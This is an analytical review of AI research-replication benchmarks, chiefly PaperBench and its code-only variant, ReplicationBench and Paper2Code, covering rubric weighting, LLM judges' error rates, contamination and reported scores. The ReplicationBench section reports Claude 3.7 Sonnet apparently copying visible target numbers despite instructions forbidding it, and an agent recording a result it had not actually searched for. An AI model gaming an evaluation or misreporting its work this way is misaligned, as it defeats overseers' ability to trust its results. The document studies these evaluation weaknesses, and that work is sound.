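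The human attempts came from eight people who held a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Starace and colleagues collected three independent attempts at each of four papers and assigned people to the papers they felt most confident about. The participants worked part-time, each had one graphics processor, and they could use ChatGPT and other AI assistants. After a week, the team graded the attempts and let only the best one for each paper continue, for up to three more weeks. The 41.4% is the average score of these best attempts after 48 hours, on the three papers for which someone worked that long. The 48 hours include time when experiments ran unattended.

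o1 scored 26.6% on the same three papers. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, since it sets the best of three human attempts against o1's average. But the humans were also slower to start. o1 was ahead for most of the first day, and the humans overtook it only after 24 hours.

o1 made most of its progress in the first hour and very little in the next 35. Starace and colleagues conclude that it could write a lot of code quickly but could not work out how to improve its submission afterwards. The rubrics may have exaggerated this plateau. An agent can pass a Code Development leaf as soon as it has written the code, so the credit that comes quickest is all available in the first hour. Most of what remains depends on debugging programs and waiting for them to finish. The humans had to do this too, though, and they kept improving.

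The best human attempts earned only 8.9% of the credit for results. Nobody in the experiment came close to replicating a whole paper, perhaps because 48 hours was too little time. Starace and colleagues estimate that each of these papers takes an expert at least several days. A model that scores above 41.4% has therefore beaten what a few skilled people managed in about two days of recorded time, which is a lower standard than a complete human replication.

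### How much of the score was for code

The rubric files contain every weight, so anyone can calculate the exact share of each kind of leaf by multiplying the weights through the trees. The published scores are enough for an estimate. Let c, e and r be the shares of the total weight on Code Development, Execution and Result Match leaves. The three shares add up to 1. If the overall score is the sum of the three separate scores, each multiplied by its share, then Claude's results with BasicAgent give

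35.4c + 1.8e + 0.7r = 21.0

Two equations can't determine all three weights, but Claude scored so low on execution and results that the split between those two barely changes the estimate for code. Code's share would be 57.1% if all the remaining weight were on Execution and 58.5% if it were all on Result Match. Code therefore seems to have carried roughly 57 to 59% of the weight.

This estimate assumes that Starace and colleagues calculated the separate scores using the rubric weights and averaged them over the papers. They don't describe their method, and they could just as naturally have deleted all the leaves of the other kinds and recalculated each tree from the leaves that remained. The two methods can give very different scores.

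Suppose a tree has two branches of equal weight. The first has a single code leaf, and the second has one code leaf and nine result leaves, all equally weighted. The code leaf in the first branch has an effective weight of 0.5, and the one in the second has 0.05. An agent that passes only the first code leaf earns 0.5 of the 0.55 available for code, or 91%. If the result leaves are removed, the second code leaf carries the full weight of its branch, and the same agent scores 50% on code.

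The other rows of the table also suggest that the assumption holds only roughly. The share of weight on code should be the same for every agent tested on the same papers, yet o1's scores with IterativeAgent imply 51 to 56%, possibly because that share differs between papers. An agent that writes its best code for the papers where code counts most will get a higher overall score than its average code score suggests. Rounding and differences in the number of runs add some error. The estimate for the human attempts is lower still, but those attempts covered only three papers, whose rubrics may put less weight on code than the rest.

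Despite these uncertainties, code appears to account for about half the weight or somewhat more. On the same assumption, at least 20 of Claude's 21 percentage points came from Code Development leaves. The designers had rejected a code-only rubric, but the agents' 2025 scores were close to half of what such a rubric would have given them.

On the three papers that humans attempted, an agent that wrote perfect code but never ran it would score an estimated 40% to 51%. The best human attempts, which included running some experiments and matching some results, averaged 41.4%.

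This weighting is defensible, because in many machine-learning projects a researcher spends most of her effort writing and debugging code. Correct code for a whole paper would be a considerable achievement and would save the next person a lot of work. But the largest part of the score appears to depend on judging correctness from source code alone. Starace and colleagues included the other kinds of leaf because a reader can't establish correctness that way. A small error, such as a reversed sign in a loss function, can easily escape a reader and ruin every result.

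### Grading only the code

Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev, a version of the benchmark that skips the clean rerun and in which the judge grades only the Code Development leaves. The main reason is cost. A 12-hour run of o1 with IterativeAgent costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20, and grading adds about $66 per paper. In Code-Dev, the agent doesn't need a GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper. The team expects that runs could also be half as long, because the agent doesn't have to carry out the experiments.

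o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, almost the same as its 43.3% on the code leaves of the full benchmark. Freedom from running experiments apparently did not help it write better code. Its full score was 24.4%, so simply switching to Code-Dev raised the reported percentage by 19 points.

Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two versions, with r = 0.48 for o1, the one model for which they report it. (An r of 1 would mean that the full score rose in exact proportion to the Code-Dev score, and an r of 0 would mean no linear relationship.) Squaring r shows that differences in Code-Dev scores accounted for about 23% of the variation in full scores. The line that best fits the data is

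full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

For a Code-Dev score of 43.4%, the line predicts a full score of 24.5%, very close to o1's actual average. It is much less accurate for individual cases, even though nearly all of o1's credit on the full benchmark also came from code. This is probably because scores vary so much from run to run and code has a different share of the weight in each paper. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a "preliminary noisy indication" of performance on PaperBench.

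Other researchers have adopted Code-Dev because it is cheaper, and have sometimes reduced it further. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) presents a collection of techniques and working code taken from papers related to the one an agent has to replicate. The study tests the collection on five PaperBench papers in Code-Dev mode and reports the best of three runs. Its highest average is 60.3%, for DeepSeek-R1 in an agent program designed to turn papers into code. The abstract describes the gains as "on PaperBench", but the 60.3% isn't comparable with the original 21.0%, which is an average across runs on 20 papers and covers all three kinds of leaf, not only code.

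### Scores since then

The highest published PaperBench score is 93.0, which Alibaba's Qwen team reported for its model Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. Qwen also lists 90.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 64.8 for its own earlier Qwen3.7-Max. Qwen says it used Code-Dev mode with BasicAgent, chose Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and averaged three runs of up to 12 hours.

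The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) reported that the model "hits 93" on PaperBench but did not mention that this score was for the code-only mode, Code-Dev. The comparable earlier score is o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev, though part of the increase could come from the change of judge, since o3-mini graded o1. Still, a rise of 50 points in about 16 months is very large. In the full benchmark, the best human attempts earned 72.4% of the credit for code on their three papers. Four of the five models in Qwen's comparison now score above that figure, though on a different set of papers.

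A Code-Dev score of 93% is consistent with a wide range of full scores. If code carries between 50% and 59% of the weight, a model that passed no Execution or Result Match leaves would get about 47 to 55%, and one that passed all of them would get about 96%. The line fitted to o1's scores gives 47%, at the bottom of this range, but this may be too low for newer models, because o1 rarely got an experiment to work and they are much better at long tasks.

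One of Qwen's demonstrations suggests that its model would score well above the minimum. According to The Decoder, Qwen3.8-Max received a paper about selecting training data for language models, with no starter code. Over about five days, it wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 training jobs and matched all six of the paper's main results. It then tried 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on a mathematics test. Qwen chose to publicize this single case, and the model had ten times as long as a PaperBench agent gets. But the demonstration shows that the model can carry a replication through to the results, which no agent did in early 2025.

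OpenAI has continued to run what appears to be the full benchmark, since it describes the task as including running experiments successfully. It publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. These tests use only the ten papers that need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data, and the agents can't browse the web. The reasoning version of GPT-5 ranked first among the models tested for that model's card in August 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max set a new high among the company's models in its November 2025 card, and GPT-5.2-Codex beat it in the December 2025 card. The cards show the scores in charts, and their text gives only the rankings.

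These scores can't be compared directly with the original 21.0% either. Leaving out papers with large datasets probably makes the experiments easier to run. Turning off web access makes some tasks harder, because the agent can't look up documentation, but it also prevents the agent from finding the authors' code.

PaperBench was one of four tests of AI self-improvement in the December card. OpenAI concluded from all four that GPT-5.2-Codex had not reached "High" capability, even though the model had set a company record on PaperBench. OpenAI defines "High" as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer, so someone still has to judge how a PaperBench percentage relates to that level. A company that did set a PaperBench threshold would need to specify the version, the papers and the judge as well as the score.

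### Public papers and public rubrics

Recent models can also score highly from memory, since they may have seen the papers and the authors' code in training. The rubrics are public too. According to its documentation, the Inspect Evals version of PaperBench automatically downloads each paper, addendum and rubric from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets.

Agents have to work out from the paper what needs replicating, but a model whose training data included the rubrics could have memorized those requirements. Even without having memorized any of the authors' code, it could benefit from having memorized, for example, that the leaf on reward encoding requires 32 bins, or that the author and engineers gave the methods a weight of 3.

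Remembering a paper's original code should help an agent most with Code Development leaves, because it can write something similar and pass the leaf immediately. For Execution and Result Match leaves, it still has to make the whole program run on a new machine, and the original repositories often lack some of the experiments. Code-Dev scores are therefore more exposed to contamination than scores on the full benchmark, and most recently published scores are Code-Dev scores.

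*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* gave agents code from related papers, excluding everything on PaperBench's blacklists. This raised their average scores by about 7 to 11 points, depending on the setup. One agent's score rose from 16% to 47% on a paper about how language models learn to avoid toxic text, but on some other papers the code made little difference or lowered the score. If code from related work can help this much, a clear memory of the original code could presumably help at least as much.

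Contamination is unlikely to explain all of the progress, though. Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max come from the same developer, and both came out long after the papers, code and rubrics became public. Yet they scored 64.8 and 93.0 under the same conditions. The newer model may have memorized more, but a 28-point gap probably also reflects a real improvement in writing research code.

OpenAI could test part of this, because Starace and colleagues kept back a further set of papers for internal use. A much higher score on the 20 public papers than on held-out papers of similar difficulty would suggest contamination. But code for the held-out papers may well be public too, so the comparison would be better at detecting leaked rubrics than remembered solutions. Ruling out both would require papers newer than the model's training data, with new rubrics written each time.

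## PaperBench: testing the automated judge

A PaperBench score combines hundreds of pass or fail verdicts, which would be slow and expensive to get from people. For their cost comparison, Starace and colleagues assumed that an expert would grade an attempt in 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200, although grading had taken tens of hours in their early trials. Testing a model takes 60 attempts, so even at that rate human grading would cost $72,000 and take one person 18 weeks. The automated judge grades the same 60 attempts for about $4,000.

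### One leaf at a time

The judge consists of a language model, usually o3-mini, and a program called SimpleJudge that selects what the model reads. SimpleJudge makes a separate request for every leaf, so the model's verdict on one leaf can't influence its verdict on the next. Each request contains the paper, both addenda, the leaf's requirement, files from the agent's submission and some of the rubric for context. In their main text, Starace and colleagues describe this context as the full rubric, but according to their appendix the model sees only the requirements above the leaf and the siblings before it. The model reads about 50 million tokens, or word fragments, per attempt, which is roughly 120,000 per leaf.

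Before the model grades a leaf, SimpleJudge chooses which files to show it. For leaves about code or execution, it drops folders that hold downloaded software. For leaves about results, it narrows the output of the clean rerun to text files likely to contain tables. If the remaining files fit in the model's context window with 10,000 tokens to spare, the model gets all of them. Otherwise, the model ranks the files by relevance to the leaf, and SimpleJudge supplies up to ten of the highest-ranked.

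The model has to do this ranking from file and folder names, before reading any of the files. If an agent puts a paper's key formula in a file called "utils2", the judge may never read it. The grading prompt makes this worse by stating that the model has every file from the attempt, even when SimpleJudge has left some out, and that it should treat anything missing as a failure. An agent can also lose credit for results it saves only as an image of a graph, because the judge reads text files and would have to find the numbers in the log of the clean rerun.

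The model first describes what a correct solution would look like according to the paper, then compares this with the files, and finally gives a score of 0 or 1 with its reasons. Under its prompt, the model must check only the requirement and give a score even when it is unsure. GPT-4o then extracts the score and a short explanation from the answer. A person can read the explanation and dispute the score, but the total includes only the 0 or 1, so a very uncertain score counts as much as an obvious one.

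### Checking the judge against people

Starace and colleagues built a second benchmark, JudgeEval, to find out how often the judge is right. It contains partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. The team wrote some of the replications from scratch and made others by altering the original authors' code. People then graded every leaf, and the team treated their grades as correct.

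The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that people also passed, and recall is the share of people's passes that the judge also passed.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If human graders pass 100 leaves and the judge also passes 100, but only 83 leaves are in both groups, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.83. A judge that passed every leaf would have perfect recall but poor precision, unless nearly all the leaves deserved to pass. Starace and colleagues calculated these measures for each paper and averaged them.

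| Judge model | F1, all leaves | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |

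o3-mini did almost as well as o1 for less than a tenth of the price, so the team chose it for the main experiments. Its accuracy was also 0.83, which means that it disagreed with people on about one leaf in six.

Most of those disagreements probably concerned code. Code Development leaves are harder to grade because the model has to work out what an unfamiliar program would do without running it, whereas for a Result Match leaf it has to find a number or trend in a file and compare it with the paper. Agents earned nearly all their credit for code in 2025, so the judge was least reliable on the leaves that decided the ranking, which are also the only leaves in Code-Dev. The judge was much better at grading results, but this made little difference because almost every agent scored close to zero on them.

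Starace and colleagues consider 0.72 acceptable for tracking progress on code. It is well above chance, but JudgeEval is a small test. Its hundreds of verdicts cover only five replication attempts, and leaves from the same attempt share the same code, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of verdicts on different attempts. The replications, especially those that started from the authors' code, may also differ from what agents submit.

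Judges can look much better on examples prepared for the test. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets, tested its judge on 109 copies of correct solutions, one for each criterion, each with a single clear violation planted in it. The judge gave the right verdict 98.2% of the time on these and on matching clean copies. But a finished spreadsheet with one planted fault is easier to grade than a half-finished research project, so *MBABench-2.0* also tested its judge on agents' real attempts.

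### How wrong verdicts change a total

An F1 score doesn't show whether the judge's totals are too high or too low. That depends on how often the judge passes bad work, how often it fails good work, and how much of the work is good.

Let p be the score that an attempt deserves. Let a be the share of failing work that the judge wrongly passes, and b the share of correct work that it wrongly fails, both measured by effective weight. The judge's total, q, is the correct work it recognizes plus the failing work it lets through:

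q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

Suppose a rubric has 100 equally weighted leaves, and a judge wrongly fails 17% of satisfied leaves and wrongly passes 17% of unsatisfied ones. An agent that satisfies 20 leaves loses 3.4 of them on average to false fails but gains 13.6 from false passes, so it scores about 30% instead of 20%. An agent that satisfies 90 leaves scores about 76%. The errors cancel only at 50 leaves, where false fails and false passes are equally common on average. The judge therefore raises weak agents' scores, lowers strong agents' scores, and shrinks the gap between the two agents in this example from 70 points to 46.

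The score at which the judge's errors cancel depends on its error rates. They cancel on average when a(1 − p) = bp, where a is the chance that the judge passes bad work, b is the chance that it fails good work, and p is the score the attempt deserves. If a is twice b, the judge gives the right total, on average, to an attempt that deserves 67%.

The published scores put some limits on these rates. As long as the judge is better than chance, its total can't fall below a, since even an attempt with nothing right would receive that much. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 5.0% on Code Development leaves, so the judge can't have passed more than about 5% of its failing code, and an error rate of 17% in both directions doesn't fit those attempts. But many agents stopped early in 2025, and a judge can easily fail a leaf when there is no code to read. It has more chances to make a mistake when an agent submits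 thousands of plausible-looking lines. The total also can't exceed 1 − b, so the judge behind Qwen3.8-Max's 93.0 on Code-Dev wrongly failed at most 7% of correct work.

Grading errors are less likely to cancel out when leaves have unequal weights, so a long rubric protects against them less than its number of leaves suggests. In the earlier example of a lopsided tree, with 4 heavy leaves and 100 light ones, it would take 75 false fails on light leaves to offset one false pass on a heavy leaf. Suppose again that the judge gets 17% of verdicts wrong at random. The total score would typically vary by about 14 points through chance alone (one standard deviation), compared with about 4 points if all 104 leaves had equal weight.

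Averaging many attempts also reduces random errors, but a judge's errors aren't all random. If the judge misinterprets a term in the paper, it may repeat the same grading error for every dataset in an experiment. If it ranks an important file too low, it may fail every leaf that depends on that file. Repeating the grading won't remove these errors.

### Grading whole branches

Most of the cost of grading comes from sending the model a separate request for every leaf, so Starace and colleagues tried cutting the tree off at a chosen depth. They combined all the requirements below each cut into one, and the judge gave the whole subtree a score between 0 and 1 instead of passing or failing each leaf.

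PaperBench reports the result for one JudgeEval submission, an attempt to replicate a paper on getting reinforcement learning past points where training stalls. That paper's rubric has 361 leaves. Grading with the tree cut at depth three cost about a tenth as much as grading every leaf, and the judge's total score was close to the one it gave with the full rubric. The team calls this work preliminary and saw cases where the method performed poorly. Close totals on one submission could also hide grading errors that cancelled out.

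If the method worked reliably, there would be less reason to divide requirements into such small leaves, which the engineers did partly to make grading easier for the judge. Starace and colleagues expect that better judges will need less finely divided rubrics, which would save some of the many hours spent writing them. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because the judge made fewer decisions but still read every detail that the engineers and authors had written down. A rubric that required only "the encoder is correct" would leave the judge to decide whether 32 bins mattered.

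Subtree grading could also leave some of the weighting to the judge. When a model gives a branch 0.6, it has to determine how much to deduct for each missing piece. The rubric's weights inside that branch no longer enter the calculation, even if the prompt includes them. The weights on the branch itself and above it would still apply.

More recent evidence suggests caution about grading several requirements at once, at least for code. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave six models several rubric items per request instead of one. Accuracy changed little on research reports, but on the logs of coding agents, every model did worse once a request contained four or five items, often by more than 10 points. The task differed slightly from scoring a branch because the models had to return a separate verdict for each item, but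 they similarly had to find evidence for many requirements in one long text.

### Newer models as judges

The batching experiment used part of RuVerBench, a benchmark that Peng and colleagues built to test whether models can check rubric items in long pieces of work by AI agents. RuVerBench has 2,458 items: 1,615 on research reports and 843 on the logs of coding agents. The reports average about 7,000 tokens and the logs about 49,000. Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4%. The team then rechecked the evidence to settle the rest.

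RuVerBench uses balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on satisfied requirements and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones. Random guessing gives 50. This matters for the coding items because agents satisfied 698 of the 843 requirements. A judge that passed everything would be right 83% of the time but would have a balanced accuracy of 50.

Of the 18 models in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on research reports, with 94.7, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding, with 89.4. The human annotators averaged 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding, measured against final labels that were partly based on their own verdicts. By spring 2026, the best models were about as good at this task as trained people. These figures can't be compared with o3-mini's F1 of 0.83, since the measures and tasks differ, but they make it likely that a current model would grade PaperBench better than the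 original judge.

It is uncertain how much better the newer models would be at judging PaperBench. RuVerBench's coding items mostly concern whether an agent did what its user asked, used its tools properly and followed the project's rules, whereas PaperBench's code leaves require the judge to understand a new machine-learning method. Peng and colleagues also removed items that were ambiguous or combined several independent conditions, but PaperBench has such leaves, including the Execution leaf quoted earlier from the forgetting paper. An earlier benchmark, *RubricEval* (2026), is even less relevant, because its 3,486 items test how accurately judges assess whether a model's response follows instructions. Running the newer models on JudgeEval would be a more direct test.

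The strongest judges in RuVerBench also made different mistakes. On average, only 16% of the errors by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped on research reports, and 21% on coding. Sometimes a model accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement, and sometimes it added a condition that the requirement didn't contain. Strictness depended on the kind of work as well as the model. In coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while the Gemini and Claude models more often overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and Claude was the strict one.

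Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict helped, especially with coding, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. The remaining mistakes were mostly ones the model made consistently. Combining votes from different models might remove more errors, since different models make different mistakes, but it would require running several judges on every leaf.

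### Comparing scores from different judges

If one judge is stricter than another, the same submission gets different scores. In *OmniaBench* (2026), a test of general-purpose AI agents, five models graded the same attempts with the same rubric and instructions. On average, two judges' scores for the same attempt differed by 6.2% of the maximum. For one attempt in 20, the average difference between pairs of judges was more than 26.6%.

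*MLIRBench* (2026), which tests how well models reason about compilers, shows how much of such a difference comes from the choice of judge. When GPT-5.4 Mini graded the same 900 answers again, none of the nine models' average scores changed by more than 1.15 points. When GPT-4.1 graded them, every average rose by 1.21 to 6.67 points. The broad ranking was more stable than the scores, but because the increases were unequal, no single correction would convert one judge's scores into the other's.

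The judge's accuracy also depends on its instructions. PaperBench's prompt includes an instruction to be strict, and Peng and colleagues tested a similar instruction on six models. On the coding items, it raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2 points, so a prompt that suited o3-mini could make a newer judge less accurate.

Clearer requirements won't necessarily solve the problem. In an experiment in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewording unclear parts of a rubric made judges agree more with each other but not more with people. Two judges can give the same score because they make the same mistake, and that mistake can make the score too high or too low. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three models were consistently stricter than human experts about whether work satisfied a rubric item.

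Using the same judge for every agent removes one source of variation, but that judge may still treat two agents differently. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied 35 versions of a coding agent that had tried to fix 250 problems in real software projects. Three language models judged each fix from the code changes alone, much as PaperBench's judge reads code for a Code Development leaf. Li compared their verdicts with the results of the projects' own tests. The judges were more likely to accept a fix that had failed the tests when it came from a more capable agent. One plausible reason is that a strong agent's mistakes look more like correct code.

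The same could be true of PaperBench. The judge passed very little of Gemini 2.0 Flash's failing code in 2025, but it might pass more of the failing code from a current agent. Part of the rise in Code-Dev scores could then come from the judge missing errors that are harder to spot. The full benchmark partly protects against this, because code that looks right but doesn't work should lose credit for execution or results.

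A natural remedy is to measure a judge's error rates on old submissions and use them to correct new scores. If a and b are known, the formula for q can be turned around:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

This correction works only if the judge has the same error rates on both sets of submissions. When Li used error rates from one version of the agent to correct the score of the next, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides by 1 − a − b, which is less than 1, so it magnifies any mismatch between the old rates and the new ones. JudgeEval's error rates, measured on five replications from 2025 or earlier, are therefore a poor basis for correcting the scores of agents from 2026. Li recommends checking a sample of both agents' current work instead.

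Inspect Evals, which hosts a version of PaperBench, tells users to keep the same judge model when they compare agents. Its instructions still give o3-mini as the example, and its judge works only with OpenAI models. But OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models the company is retiring, gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for both o3-mini and o1. By November, o3-mini was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, presumably because the company had shut it down. The version of GPT-4o that extracts the judge's verdicts is due to be shut down on January 14, 2027.

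Anyone who tests a new agent now has to choose another judge, and most can no longer run o1 for comparison. They would need o1's submissions from 2025 so that the new judge could grade both agents' work.

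## ReplicationBench and Paper2Code: other roles for authors

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 astrophysics papers and doesn't need a language model as judge, because every answer is a number that a simple program can check. The papers' authors wrote most of the questions and decided how close an answer had to be, and some later read through what the agents had done. *Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) brought authors in only at the end, to rank programs that AI systems had written from their papers. In *PaperBench*, the papers' authors approved rubrics that engineers had drafted.

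### Authors as examiners

Most astrophysicists do their daily work entirely on computers, and much of their data is public, so an agent can attempt the same work without a laboratory or a telescope. Ye and colleagues invited researchers to submit papers and also approached some authors directly. Each paper had to be peer-reviewed, report several numerical results, and need less than six hours of computing on a workstation with one graphics processor. When a small part of a paper needed more computing, the authors supplied intermediate data. At least one author also had to be willing to work closely with the team.

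Seventeen of the 20 papers share at least one author with ReplicationBench, so to a large extent the same people did the research, chose the questions and supplied the answers. The objection that PaperBench's authors were judging their own work applies here too.

The 20 papers have 111 tasks in total. In one of the easiest, the agent gets a table of measurements from the Gaia space telescope and counts the stars that meet four conditions, such as lying within about 815 light-years of the Sun along the plane of the galaxy. The expected answer is 864,268. In one of the hardest, the agent has to write the core of Abacus, a program that simulates how gravity moves matter in the universe, and compare the forces it computes with those from a high-precision method. The expected median error is 0.000011.

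Some tasks ask for several numbers, and the agent gets credit only if all of them are right. One example asks for the locations of three peaks in the distribution of black-hole masses, with a lower and an upper bound for each, nine numbers in all. The printed instructions, which the team may have shortened, don't say what order to give the bounds in, and the answer key lists the upper one first. Numerical grading removes the judge's discretion, but an agent with the right values could still fail by giving the bounds in the wrong order.

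ReplicationBench also records which tasks depend on earlier ones, something PaperBench's designers wished they had done. Ye and colleagues gave the paper authors detailed guidance but acknowledge that the authors still differed in how they divided papers into tasks and rated their difficulty.

The black-hole task comes from an extension that required less human work. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted 58 tasks for 11 more papers, and astrophysicists reviewed and selected them. Agents scored between 12% and 25% on these tasks in a single run, slightly better overall than on the original set.

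### Setting weights and tolerances

Each task has a difficulty rating from 1 (a few minutes) to 9 (several weeks), based on how long it would take an expert who isn't one of the paper's authors. PaperBench's weights reflect importance instead.

However, ReplicationBench's main score doesn't use the ratings. It gives every paper equal weight and divides that weight equally among the paper's tasks. In the two papers with only two tasks, each task makes up 2.5% of the total score, compared with 0.5% in the paper with ten. Authors show what they consider important by choosing which results to ask about, and results they leave out don't affect the score.

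Ye and colleagues also report a difficulty-weighted score but don't give the formula. If the rating itself is the weight, a task that takes weeks counts nine times as much as one that takes minutes. That is far less than the difference in labour, because the rating scale is logarithmic. Weighting by hours would instead make the score depend heavily on a few tasks. Suppose that a rating of 1 means five minutes, a 9 means three 40-hour weeks, and each step multiplies the time by the same factor. The four tasks rated 9 would then carry about half the total weight of the 111 tasks, and an agent that solved everything else would score only about 50%.

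Authors supplied a tolerance with each answer, to allow for random sampling and for small numerical differences between equally correct programs. A submitted answer is right if it is within that tolerance of the published value. An author who has run the analysis many times should know how much the result varies, and that knowledge is a better basis for a tolerance than PaperBench's instruction to be "reasonable". But Ye and colleagues give no common rule for choosing tolerances, and one author may be much stricter than another.

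Researchers in other fields have accepted looser matches. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analyses of 48 social-science papers that people had already verified as reproducible. For the three best agents, more than 85% of the coefficients had the same sign as the originals, and more than 70% fell within the 95% confidence interval. Matching the sign is a weak test, since random guessing would get half of them right. The confidence interval is a stricter test, but its width reflects sampling uncertainty. An agent that analyses the same sample doesn't face that uncertainty, so its estimate can fall inside the interval even if its analysis differs from the original.

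### What the agents scored

Agents had up to six hours per paper and could run code. The table gives results for seven models. The last column comes from a separate test in which Ye and colleagues removed the tools for running code and made the models guess.

| | Average score | Best of several attempts | Weighted by difficulty | Guessing without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 39% | 19% | 5.0% |
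| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 36% | 17% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 33% | 17% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 28% | 15% | 1.8% |
| o3 | 16% | 31% | 13% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 33% | 12% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 22% | 12% | 8.0% |

The standard deviations are 2 to 3 points, so the order of neighbouring models means little. Weighting by difficulty lowers every score, because agents do worse on harder tasks, but it barely changes the ranking. Scores are much higher when only the best of several attempts counts, which suggests that agents can do many of the tasks, but not reliably.

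Many agents gave up early, as they had on PaperBench. The median run lasted 40 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two minutes for o4-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 88% of the tasks and got 22% right, so it gave a wrong answer far more often than no answer. Agents had instructions to leave a result blank if they couldn't calculate it.

The newest of these models dates from September 2025, and later results are hard to find. Harbor, a tool that runs agent tests, has a version called *replicationbench* that contains 90 of the 111 tasks and lists no scores. It leaves out three of the papers entirely, so any scores on it won't be directly comparable with those in the table. The closest recent evidence is from the 2026 science edition of Terminal-Bench, which has different tasks. Claude Opus 5 ranked first there, solving 30.0%. That benchmark's organizers look for tasks that frontier agents find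 hard, so Opus 5 could do considerably better on ReplicationBench.

### Right answers and right methods

Ye and colleagues want to measure both correctness (whether the results are accurate) and faithfulness (whether the agent followed the paper's methods). Agents are told that graders will check both. But the published score covers only the final numbers, which an agent can sometimes get without doing the research.

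The easiest way to match a paper's target numbers is to copy them, so ReplicationBench used a language model to blank them out, at a cost of less than $5 per paper. In a single run with the numbers left in, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19% to 46%, although its instructions forbade copying. GPT-5 and the two newer Claude models did no better with the numbers visible. Blanking them out makes the task harder than ordinary replication, because a person repeating an experiment can notice a bug by comparing their result with the published one.

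Models can also answer from memory. No model guessed more than 9% of the answers, so Ye and colleagues don't regard leakage as a concern, but 9% is large compared with scores of 14% to 22%. o4-mini got 8.0% without running any code and 14% with it. Subtracting 8.0% from 14% would give the agent too little credit, because it may have properly calculated some answers that it could also have guessed.

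To assess the methods directly, ten authors read the logs of three models working on their papers. An author with several papers in the benchmark read logs only for the one on which agents had scored highest, which probably made the ratings more favourable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 4.26 out of 5 for understanding the task and 3.39 for execution. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 3.08 and 2.81, and o3 got 3.25 and 3.03. A 3 for execution means the solution basically works, with minor problems. These ratings don't count toward the benchmark score.

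One author's comments show that an agent can get the numbers wrong and still impress an expert. In a paper on calibrating radio receivers, o3 had to calculate how strongly the data supported each of a series of increasingly complex models. The support should rise steeply to a peak and then fall slowly as the models become too complex. o3 found that shape but put the peak in the wrong place because it used a different formula from the one given in the paper. The author judged that o3 had replicated the "spirit" of the task, but the automatic grading gives no credit for wrong numbers.

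In another case, an author found an error that someone outside the field could easily have missed. The paper studied gas in distant galaxies. Its method separates each spectral line, a peak in the light at one wavelength, into a narrow part and a broad part, and its findings concern the gas that produces the broad part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet separated the two fairly successfully in the first task. In the next, it wrote new code that fitted only one curve, then recorded that there was no broad part. A reader would wrongly conclude that the agent had looked for one and found nothing. In the last task, it combined measurements of the two kinds of gas into a single result. Numerical grading can mark such a result wrong, but someone who knew the research had to explain why.

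### Authors as judges

Seo and colleagues asked authors for a different kind of judgment. They built PaperCoder, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. It uses language models to plan a software project from a paper, work out what each file must do, and write the files. In their main test, on 90 papers, o3-mini rated each program's correctness from 1 to 5. The author study checked whether people who knew the research agreed with those ratings.

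Thirteen authors took part in the first version of the study. A later version lists 21 papers, and its percentages correspond to 25 judgments, so some papers may have had more than one judge. Participants earned $15 an hour and evaluated papers on which they were the first author. They began by listing the components that someone would need to implement. They then ranked ten anonymous programs, in three groups, by how well each re-implemented the methods and experiments "as intended by the paper". Next they picked the best program overall, explained their choice, and said whether that program would make replication easier than starting from scratch. Finally, they checked PaperCoder's program against their own list of components.

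PaperCoder won 22 of the 25 overall choices (88%), and 92% of the judges said working from their favourite would be easier than starting from scratch. The competition was fairly weak. One rival program came from a model that had seen only the paper's abstract, one from a model that wrote everything in response to a single request, and two from systems designed for ordinary software. The others came from PaperCoder running on smaller models.

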